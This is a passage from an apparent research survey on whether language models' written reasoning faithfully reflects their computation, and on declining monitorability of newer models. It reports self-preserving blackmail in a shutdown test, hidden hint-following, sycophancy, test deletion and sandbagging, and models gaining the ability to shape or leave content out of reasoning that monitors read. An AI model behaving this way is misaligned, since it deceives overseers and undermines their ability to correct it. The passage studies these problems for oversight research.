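The measure has the same weakness as pass@*N*, because each extra attempt adds another chance of success. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, faithful@16 would be about 90%, but 87% of responses would still not mention the professor.

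Zaman and Srivastava argue that the measure does not just pick out occasional faithful responses, because it rises steadily with *k* and because occasional faithfulness would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. Neither reason is convincing. The measure can never fall as *k* increases, whatever the cause. And if a metadata hint had a 0.1% chance of being mentioned in each response, its faithful@16 would be only 1.6%, so different starting rates could produce both the steep curve and the flat ones.

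Their automated judge was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Repeated sampling gives the judge more chances to make a false report. If it wrongly reported a mention in 5% of responses, faithful@16 would be 56% for a model that never mentioned the hint.

The criticism still refutes the claim that omitting a hint proves the stated reasons false, since GPT-3.5 may really have weighed the nurses' skills. But it doesn't make the explanations more useful to someone looking for hidden influences. An employer who wants to know whether gender affected a hiring decision can't find out from an explanation that leaves gender out, even if everything in it is true. Someone monitoring a model for cheating usually sees only one response, so it doesn't help that another sample might have mentioned the stolen answer key.

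### Predicting answers from stated reasons

A different approach is to test whether the stated reasons help someone predict what the model will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) developed this idea for language models. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then infers how the model would answer other questions. A good explanation should be general enough to support inferences about new questions, and precise enough that those inferences match what the model does. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites an early finding that people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing they were did not correlate with how well they supported predictions.

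Newer results are better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests lose their value as models stop following hints. They quote Anthropic's admission in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of reasoning faithfulness. The hints in Young's main results still changed about a third of the answers, so the problem isn't universal.

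Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then changed one or two facts about the case. Five other models predicted the new answers, once with the original explanation and once without it. The score, called normalised simulatability gain, is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 75% to 84%, they add 9 points out of a possible 25, so the gain is 36%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Average scores by subject ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Part of the shortfall comes from randomness in the models' answers. For Qwen3-32B, which scored 36%, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached only 78%.

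A predictor could do better with an explanation simply because any sensible explanation helps, whoever wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had given for the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
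| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were consistently better than the substitutes, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes, written by other models without access to the original model's computation, provided 88–95% of the gain. The score therefore mostly measures the value of a sensible explanation, and only two to four points are evidence of self-knowledge.

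Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading: all five predictors who read them predicted the new answer incorrectly. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that when the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

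Good predictions don't prove that an explanation is true. Consider again a program that cancels digits in the four lucky fractions and divides by the greatest common factor in all the others. If it explained its answer to 16/64 by saying that it had divided by 16, the explanation would correctly predict its answer to every other fraction of that shape, and would still be false. For this reason, Parcalabescu and Frank have argued that many tests of faithfulness measure only consistency. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) accepts consistency as the goal and proposes training models so that their descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. That would be enough for a user who only wants to predict the next answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that there is no gold-standard measure of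 faithfulness, and recommends using several imperfect ones together.

### Attempts to improve faithfulness

Training models to solve harder problems isn't enough to make them mention hints reliably. Anthropic expected such training to make Claude rely more on its written reasoning and so mention hints more often. The rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

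Hase and Potts trained directly for faithfulness. They rewarded reasoning that let another model predict how the answer would change without the hint, and had the trained model rewrite reasoning that failed this test. On a set of logic questions, the share of influenced answers that a monitor could detect rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. The answer is as sycophantic after training as before, but the reasoning now states that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that the model will adjust its response to match her view.

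The improvement carried over to new hints that favoured an answer, but barely to hints against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect, where the combined score rose only from 53% to 57%. When Hase and Potts trained models on ordinary variations of a question instead of hints, predictions improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, this was because the answers became more predictable, not because the reasoning became more informative. The training seems to teach models to report a familiar kind of influence more than to describe their reasoning in general.

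*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tries to avoid this dependence on particular hints by training models so that the question affects the answer through the written reasoning. Luo and colleagues leave the model unchanged and alter the question. A second model removes all information that the explanation didn't give as a reason for the answer, and the original model answers again without seeing its first response. In the nursing example, the second question would leave out the candidates' genders, so they could no longer influence the choice.

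This method always gets a perfect score on the hint test because it deletes any hint that the reasoning doesn't credit. A more informative measure is the correlation between how much each piece of information affects the answer and how often the explanation credits it. On questions with hints, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. On questions about social stereotypes, the gains were smaller and the margins of error overlapped. The method also doesn't correct explanations that credit information with no effect on the answer. If a model claimed to have chosen a nurse for her problem-solving skills when they had no effect, the skills would stay in the question and the false claim could appear again.

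## Testing stated reasoning by editing the text and reading the internals

Changing the question can reveal an influence that the stated reasoning leaves out, but it doesn't show whether the model used the steps it wrote. An evaluator can test that by editing the steps. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by writing, "The greatest common factor is 16. Then 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4. The answer is 1/4."

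| Edit | What the model receives | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | Only the first sentence, with a request to answer at once | Whether it still answers 1/4 |
| Delete a step | Everything except the second sentence | Whether it still answers 1/4 |
| Insert an error | "The greatest common factor is 8", to continue from there | Whether it ends with 2/8 |
| Resample | The text before a chosen sentence, to continue many times | How often it ends with 1/4, with and without that sentence |

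If editing the stated reasoning reliably changes the answer, the text has some influence on the answer. Researchers have often also used the share of changed answers as a measure of faithfulness, which is much harder to justify.

### Cutting the text short and inserting errors

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there. The last two columns below give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where the researchers cut or altered the reasoning.

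| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting short | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model could answer almost all the easy science questions without reasoning, so editing its reasoning had little effect. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only a point, yet cutting it short changed about a quarter of the answers. The reasoning presumably corrected some answers and made nearly as many wrong.

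The multiple-choice format can hide the effect of a mistake inserted into a model's reasoning. In one AQuA question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. They describe this as picking the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer. If the model had picked 7.2%, the test would have recorded no change, even though the model had followed the mistake.

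Two further tests checked whether the reasoning helped because of something other than its content. Replacing the text with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computation alone was not enough. Rewording the text left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a code hidden in the phrasing.

Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models scored lower on most tasks and concluded that these models' reasoning was less faithful. A simpler explanation is that larger models needed the text less.

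### Easy and hard problems

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied how the influence of the text depends on difficulty. They collected correct solutions by the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, altered one step in each, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

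| Questions | Accuracy before the edit | Continuations that followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

This comparison varied both the dataset and the kind of error. The errors in GSM8K were changed numbers, while those in the other datasets were false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is correct. Jia and Mu therefore tried both kinds of error on GSM8K and on the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard.

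| Error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

A regression on all the paper's data attributes 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. That seems to overstate the role of difficulty. The regression ranks multistep arithmetic as the hardest category, but false statements misled the model less often there than on MMLU. Within multistep arithmetic, the kind of error made a difference of 46 points.

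The comparison between MMLU subjects is more convincing because the questions share a format and the errors were of the same kinds. The model followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. People who checked a random sample of continuations found the same order across the three question sets, but with smaller differences: 0% for GSM8K, 15% for MMLU and 24% for BIG-Bench Hard. The automatic labels gave 44% for the BIG-Bench Hard part of that sample, partly because the scoring program misread answers that were words or letters.

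Training may matter as well as difficulty. A small model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 followed only 2.7% of errors on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, although it was less accurate than Gemma on both. Jia and Mu suggest that this training taught it to check its own work.

On an easy problem, an error in the text may be a false alarm for someone monitoring the model, because the model does not use that step. On a hard problem the error matters more, but the model may act on it before anyone can intervene. Jia and Mu state that they measured how the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the computation.

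### Resampling from a chosen sentence

A model may discard an inserted sentence because it would never have written it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, avoid this by having the model write the replacement. They keep the text before a chosen sentence, generate the rest 100 times, and compare the outcomes when the sentence's content is present and absent. Models often express the same idea again later, so the researchers keep resampling until it no longer appears. A sentence's "resilience" is the number of attempts this takes.

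They applied this to a well-known test in which a model reads company emails and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." In four reasoning models, such sentences took about one to four attempts to remove, and removing them hardly changed what the models did. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when behaviour is identical, was only 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, that would be a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

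This is evidence that writing about survival did not cause the blackmail. It is weaker evidence about the motive, because the emails about the shutdown were still in the prompt and could have affected the model's computation even if it wrote nothing about survival. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such effects, and they tested this claim in only one scenario.

They also inserted sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from other responses had average effects near zero, but sentences the model generated itself at that point sometimes eliminated the blackmail. Tests that insert artificial text, including those by Lanham's team and by Jia and Mu, may therefore understate how much the text matters.

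A third experiment looked at reasoning that follows a hint without mentioning it. Macar and colleagues found 40 questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a certain wrong answer. For each question, they picked one response that gave this answer without mentioning the professor, and gave the first few sentences of its reasoning to the same model without the hint. The more sentences the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. They conclude that the hint nudges many small decisions, and that the reasoning is biased but genuine. The experiment doesn't settle this, because an argument invented to support a fixed answer could also become more persuasive as it goes on.

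### Steps that look important

Resampling also gives a way to test whether a reader can tell which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step as

P(final answer | text including the step) − P(final answer | text before the step),

and estimated each probability from 50 continuations. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from 52% to 94%. Both sentences look like routine self-checking.

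Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance by more than 10 points, and only 1.8% of steps in their main test did. The readers were language models, and without special training even the best was far less accurate than a perfect reader could be on such noisy estimates. Training on examples helped unevenly. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained readers ranked as most important, the share that were consequential depended on whether the solution was correct.

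| Solutions | Trained readers | Limit set by noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Right final answer | 8–16% | 72% |

In wrong answers, the consequential step was often the last one, where the model stated an answer that its reasoning hadn't led to. Such a step is easy to spot, which may partly explain the success with wrong answers. Readers would like to find the moment of insight in correct solutions, but the text there gave much less indication of which step was consequential.

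A step that resampling scores as unimportant may still be necessary. Suppose a model simplifying 16/64 works out that the greatest common factor is 16 every time it is resampled. Writing this down doesn't change its chance of answering 1/4, so the step scores zero. But if someone changes the 16 to an 8 and the model follows the text, the answer becomes 2/8. Error insertion then shows that the answer depends on the step. Both results are correct because the two methods measure different things.

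Du and colleagues found that the share of responses that were likely to be right from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61% when they turned on a model's extended reasoning. They infer that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But their estimates let the model complete its reasoning every time, so a high chance of being right at the start could also mean that the model reliably works out the answer along the way. They sometimes seem to forget this possibility.

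### Why sensitivity to edits is not faithfulness

An answer can stay the same after every edit to the explanation even when the explanation is true. A model that does divide by 16 may do so again after someone deletes the sentence describing that step, or it may correct an inserted error. Edits can also change the answer when the explanation is false. A model may choose an answer because of a hint, generate an argument for it, and then depend on that argument because it couldn't have reached the answer on its own.

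Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found this pattern in a benchmark of explanations that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. Its step-removal score is the average of

|P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text without the step)|

over all steps. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 with the full text, and 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 after the removal of each of three steps, the changes are 0.1, 0 and 0.6, and the score is 0.23. A higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful explanation.

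The study measured how often this score ranked a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one, where guessing would give 0.5. It also tested a language model that judged each explanation just by reading it.

| Method | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-removal score | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Language model as judge | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

For correct answers, the step-removal score averaged 0.23 for explanations that people considered faithful and 0.41 for those they considered invented after the fact, the reverse of the intended order. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model can recover from a missing step if it has solved the problem, but not if it has only built an argument around an answer.

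For wrong answers, none of the algorithmic measures in the study, including this score, did detectably better than chance, although the margins of error leave room for a modest effect. This is a serious gap because 69% of the unfaithful explanations in the benchmark accompanied wrong answers. Using only whether the answer was wrong to identify unfaithful explanations scored 0.70, better than any of the algorithmic measures.

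The labels may also be unreliable. The annotators judged the text without observing the computation, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned against. The annotators probably also knew which answers were right, and may have been harsher on the wrong ones. Angdembay and colleagues therefore ran a second test without annotators. They collected problems that a model had got wrong until it received a hint, and kept only the explanations that didn't mention the hint. The step-removal score again pointed the wrong way, at 0.39 for a Llama model and 0.25 for a Qwen model. These labels are also uncertain, since a fresh attempt without the hint solved 59% of the supposedly hint-dependent problems.

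### An addition with two routes

Reading a model's internals could avoid some of these problems, because the evaluator looks for the method itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a replacement for part of the model, built from 30 million features. Each feature responds to a pattern that people can often name, such as "a number ending in 6". For a given prompt, they traced which features contributed to which others and to the answer, producing what they call an attribution graph.

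For 36 + 59, the graph contained two routes that worked at the same time:

1. An approximate route combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and produced "the sum is near 92".
2. An exact route combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and produced "the sum ends in 5".

Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so together the routes give the right answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

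That explanation justifies the answer, but it seems to misdescribe how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process, so its explanations need not match how it adds.

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it by changing features in the original. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model predicted a publication year in a citation. Adding the journal's volume number, 36, to the year before its founding, 1959, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

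This is about as direct as evidence on faithfulness gets, but there is little of it. The researchers report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those examples, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. So the addition graph doesn't strictly rule out a third route that carries the 1, though the two routes it shows are enough to explain the answer.

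### Probes, unlearning and graphs of single steps

Probes, the simple classifiers introduced earlier, require far fewer resources than circuit tracing. Angdembay and colleagues trained one to separate honest errors from unfaithful ones, which the algorithmic measures had failed to do. On a Llama model it scored 0.67 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. On a Qwen model it scored 0.55, which could be chance. The Llama probe's scores were almost uncorrelated with the language-model judge's, so the probe seems to detect something the judge does not.

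A model may not use the information that a probe can read from its internal state. Jia and Mu trained a probe that predicted with 86% accuracy whether Gemma would follow an inserted error. They then pushed the model's internal state along directions taken from such probes. Even the strongest version of this intervention changed the outcome in only 14 of the 57 cases in which the model had followed the error.

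Probes also learn the mistakes in their labels. An early version of Jia and Mu's labels relied on keywords such as "wait", and a probe trained on them distinguished the three kinds of response with 99.9% accuracy. With better labels and the same internal data, accuracy fell to 75.0%.

Unlearning changes the model instead of the text. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) adjust some of a model's parameters until a sentence from its reasoning becomes less likely. They then ask the question again without letting the model reason in writing. If the answer changes, they infer that the model had relied on the knowledge in that sentence. The method addresses a weakness of deleting text, that the model still knows what the deleted sentence said.

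In tests of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on school science questions, unlearning a step changed the answer for 39.6% of explanations, and inserting a mistake changed it for 16.2%. Unlearning had the larger effect in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Tutek and colleagues treat the unlearning rate as a lower bound on faithfulness, because a model may be able to reach the same answer another way. Some changes may be accidental, since unlearning a step also changed about 1.7% of the Llama model's answers to other questions from the same set. If accidental changes are equally common on the target question, an explanation with five steps has about an 8% chance of being counted as faithful by accident.

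Participants' ratings of how well each step supported the answer were again a poor guide to the effect of unlearning that step, with a correlation of only 0.15. The method also works better on facts than on arithmetic, because facts are easier to remove. It works only where the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, so it can't test the hard problems on which the text matters most.

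*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses circuit tracing to build an attribution graph, with up to 4,096 features, for each step of the written reasoning. A classifier then uses the graph to predict whether the step is correct. The paper tests this method on logic, arithmetic and GSM8K word problems. The method automates what Lindsey and colleagues did by hand, but it checks whether a step is correct, not whether the step describes the model's computation.

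Wang, He and colleagues (2026) try to detect directly whether a model's explanations are faithful in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They translate the model's internal state into the words it makes more likely, then track how these words change across layers and over the course of the reasoning. A classifier trained on these patterns averaged 75% on explanations by a Qwen model and 74% on those by a Llama model, compared with 66% and 64% for the best existing methods. Guessing would give 50%. This is a real improvement, but a detector that is wrong a quarter of the time can't establish whether a particular explanation is faithful.

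### Measures that disagree

The same study shows how much the ranking of methods depends on the questions. These are its results for three existing methods on the Qwen model, where guessing would again score 50%.

| Method | BonaFide | AQuA | LogiQA | TruthfulQA | HLE-Bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the text short | 53.7% | 57.8% | 69.5% | 72.2% | 50.5% |
| Language model as judge | 58.1% | 67.3% | 60.6% | 57.1% | 44.4% |
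| Probe at the end of the text | 81.9% | 73.0% | 56.1% | 55.9% | 51.7% |

The probe does best of the three on the first two sets. On the next two, it does worst and cutting the text short does best. On HLE-Bio, a set of difficult biology questions, none of the three does much better than guessing. The language-model judge does poorly overall, although a different judge did best in the study by Angdembay and colleagues, which used the last four of these question sets.

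Some of the disagreement is noise. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested six families of detectors on almost 15,000 explanations from eight models. More than 80% of the instability in verdicts came from random seeds, rather than from irrelevant changes to things like wording or language, which they had expected to be the main cause. Combining four runs of a detector was nearly as reliable as their own, more elaborate method. But every existing detector also did substantially worse on unfamiliar kinds of data, which repeated runs don't fix.

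Researchers have no agreed standard to test the measures against, so more data alone won't settle which measure is right. Human labels depend on reading the text, and planted hints cover only one kind of unfaithfulness. Researchers can also instruct a model to justify a given answer, which produces clean examples in any quantity. But Angdembay and colleagues found that probes trained on such examples did no better than chance on the errors people had labelled unfaithful. For the Llama model, probes trained on explanations that followed a hint did somewhat better.

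Tests that rely only on edits also have a limit that no standard could remove. Mohammad and colleagues prove that if two mechanisms respond identically to every edit, no detector that sees only those responses can tell which of them is faithful. For example, one program might simplify 16/64 by finding the greatest common factor and dividing by it. Another might cancel the 6s, write the same explanation, and switch to the answer the text implies if someone has edited it. Both answer 1/4 when the text is intact and 2/8 when an evaluator changes the factor to 8. The evaluator would have to read the code to find out which program's explanation matches its method.

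## What is lost when no reasoning can be read

Evaluators can edit a model's reasoning, or check whether it mentions a hint, only if the reasoning is written down. Leading models usually wrote out their reasoning on hard tasks, partly because they couldn't solve those tasks otherwise. They can now do more without writing it out, and outsiders often see only part of what they do write.

### What evaluators use the text for

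AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models to monitor other models during training, evaluation and deployment, according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). These monitors may read the stated reasoning, the actions or both. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

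*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) lists several things that researchers have learned by reading models' reasoning. Models that exploited a flaw in their training, or obeyed a malicious instruction on a website, often wrote that they were doing so. The reasoning has also revealed bugs in test software and cases where a model had memorised the answers. GPT-5.2's knowledge of the unspecified `edit_only` parameter is a similar case, since the output alone would have shown only that the model passed.

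A record of actions can show that an agent deleted a test, but it is much less useful for deciding whether an agent scored low because it lacked an ability or because it chose not to use it.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, scores a monitor by multiplying the rate at which it detects a behaviour by the rate at which it correctly finds none. Hase and Potts used a similar score but took the square root of the product. Without the square root, a monitor that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25. The score depends on both the monitor and the model it reads, so a low score could mean that the text is uninformative or that the monitor is weak.

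### Why hard tasks leave a written trace

Korbak and colleagues accept that stated reasoning is an incomplete account of the computation, but they give two reasons why it is still useful evidence. On hard enough tasks, models have to write out their reasoning because of how they work. They also tend to write it out when they don't have to, though training could change that tendency.

Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, in which a stack of layers processes the text so far and produces the next token. Information moves up through the layers and can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. A long enough chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before, must therefore go through the text.

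Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has 100 layers and each can carry out one step. A problem that takes 1,000 sequential steps needs ten passes, so the model has to write something after each of the first nine. A problem that takes 80 steps fits in one pass and needn't leave any written trace. A problem with 1,000 independent steps needn't leave one either, because the model can work on many of them at once, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with its two routes for 36 + 59.

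Korbak and colleagues conclude that Transformers must use their written reasoning as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand this reasoning by default. The second conclusion is an observation about current models, which learn to write from human writing. It could stop being true if developers trained models much more heavily on rewards for final answers, or rewarded reasoning for looking good.

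The argument also doesn't show that the model will write down the part an evaluator cares about. A model working on a long physics problem may have to record its intermediate numbers, but it could choose the formula without writing down why. Recent models get past monitors more often than earlier ones in tests designed to provoke this, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, objects that a model can reason in text about the harmless parts of a task and leave out the rest. This objection seems right, and Korbak and colleagues had already conceded it.

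### How much models can do without writing

Whether a task is "sufficiently difficult" depends on how much a model can work out before it writes anything. AISI's December 2026 figures express this as the time a strong student would need to solve the mathematics problems, about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and at most six for earlier models.

That is an increase of nearly seven times. In September, AISI had put Astra at about 30 minutes. It cautioned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training and that testing time had been short, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*. The first caution matters a lot for this kind of test, because a model that has memorised an answer doesn't need to work it out.

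The time a student needs is also a poor measure of how many dependent steps a problem takes. A student might spend half an hour looking for an idea that a model recognises immediately. So the figure doesn't show that Astra could silently plan for 40 minutes' worth of work on a computer network or a business decision.

A model's depth also doesn't show how much it can work out without writing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If the ability to solve problems without writing grew much faster than depth, models must be getting more out of each pass, recalling more, or both. Korbak's limit on sequential steps would still hold, but fewer tasks would reach it.

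In their November 2026 study, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues linked the ability to reason without writing to how well a model predicts text, which they measured by its perplexity. If a model gives the *n* tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 give a perplexity of 4, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

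The study uses two proxies for monitorability, how well a model can reason without writing and how well it can control what its written reasoning looks like. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues call both imperfect. The test of silent reasoning measures how much an evaluator would lose if a model stopped writing out its reasoning. A model that could answer silently may still write everything out, and the test doesn't measure how often it will.

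### A reassuring result that did not last

In March 2026, results on the second proxy looked good. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. Thirteen models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Their reasoning often contained statements that they were failing, after which they continued to fail.

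Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one small open model, control fell by more than a factor of ten during that training. OpenAI inferred that models might also be unable to disguise their reasoning from a monitor. It said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low, and proposed to keep measuring it as an early warning.

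The warning came within about six months. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for Astra, which compares reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

| Model | Texts that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the March range, because control is easier in shorter texts and the table leaves out the long ones. But the three models in the table had texts of similar length, so length can't explain the rise. Tomek Korbak, who worked on both the 2025 paper and the March study, reported that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. The November study also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control.

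Following an instruction about lowercase letters is very different from hiding a motive. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but 凤凰网科技 reports that they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models that it had explicitly told to leave content out, and gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

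Direct measurements, like the proxies, show monitorability declining. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. Astra writes less than those models, but this can't fully explain the decrease, because monitors with access to both reasoning and actions also did worse with Astra than with Sol at most output lengths. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged a decline for Gemini 4 Argon. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), who tested models for AISI before their release, report that several of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

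### The dispute over the cause

Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that, according to OpenAI, Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, though nobody intended this. Pachocki attributes the change partly to models becoming better at reasoning without words and at manipulating their own reasoning. He also says that their reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages.

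*Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that general progress explains a decline this large. AISI's September estimate was 30 minutes, but the paper would have expected 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's other abilities. One possible cause is recurrent depth, a design that lets a model process the same text several times before it writes the next token. OpenAI says Astra uses little recurrent depth and that the effect is small.

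The November study is consistent with both explanations, because it found that lower perplexity and some architectural changes each improve silent reasoning. OpenAI's explanation is more worrying, because a developer can undo a design choice but would be reluctant to give up a model's general ability. The 25 experts AISI interviewed for its May 2026 report disagreed about whether designs that reason entirely inside the network will replace written reasoning.

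### What outsiders can read

A model's written reasoning is evidence only for people who can see it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary and withheld the full text, citing user experience, competitive advantage, and the wish to keep open the option of monitoring the text. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but three months later, with Claude 4, it began to summarise longer reasoning and offered the full text to some developers on request. DeepSeek published the parameters of R1, so anyone who runs that model can read everything it writes. Because policies have differed between companies and between models from the same company, an evaluator has to find out whether each system provides its full reasoning or a summary.

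The monitoring argument for keeping reasoning secret is that publishing it would change what models write. If users could read the reasoning, companies would want it to look safe and inoffensive, and might train models to make it so, which would make it less informative. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation about showing it to users, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* declines to recommend publication. The Forum represents companies that also have commercial reasons for secrecy, but the argument is still plausible. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the text from outside evaluators who would keep it confidential.

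Some evaluators have more access than the public. AISI tests models before their release, and its December findings include a sentence from Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning. Outside researchers who investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents also relied heavily on written reasoning. But access to the text isn't always enough. AISI couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors can oversee Astra as an agent. OpenAI also doesn't offer the public the setting in which Astra answers without reasoning, so other researchers can't repeat the measurement behind the 30-minute estimate.

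Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to publish monitorability results when they release a model. Under the EU's code of practice, developers report these results to the AI Office, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. A regulator could learn from such a report that a model's reasoning is uninformative, but someone judging a particular answer would still need the text of the reasoning.

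### What a summary does to a verdict

A summary of a model's reasoning can omit an error, correct it without marking the change, or make sound reasoning look incomplete. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions with correct answers, but the reasoning in 100 of them is unsound. Suppose also that the summaries preserve the error in 40 of those 100 and leave an apparent gap in 45 of the 900 sound ones.

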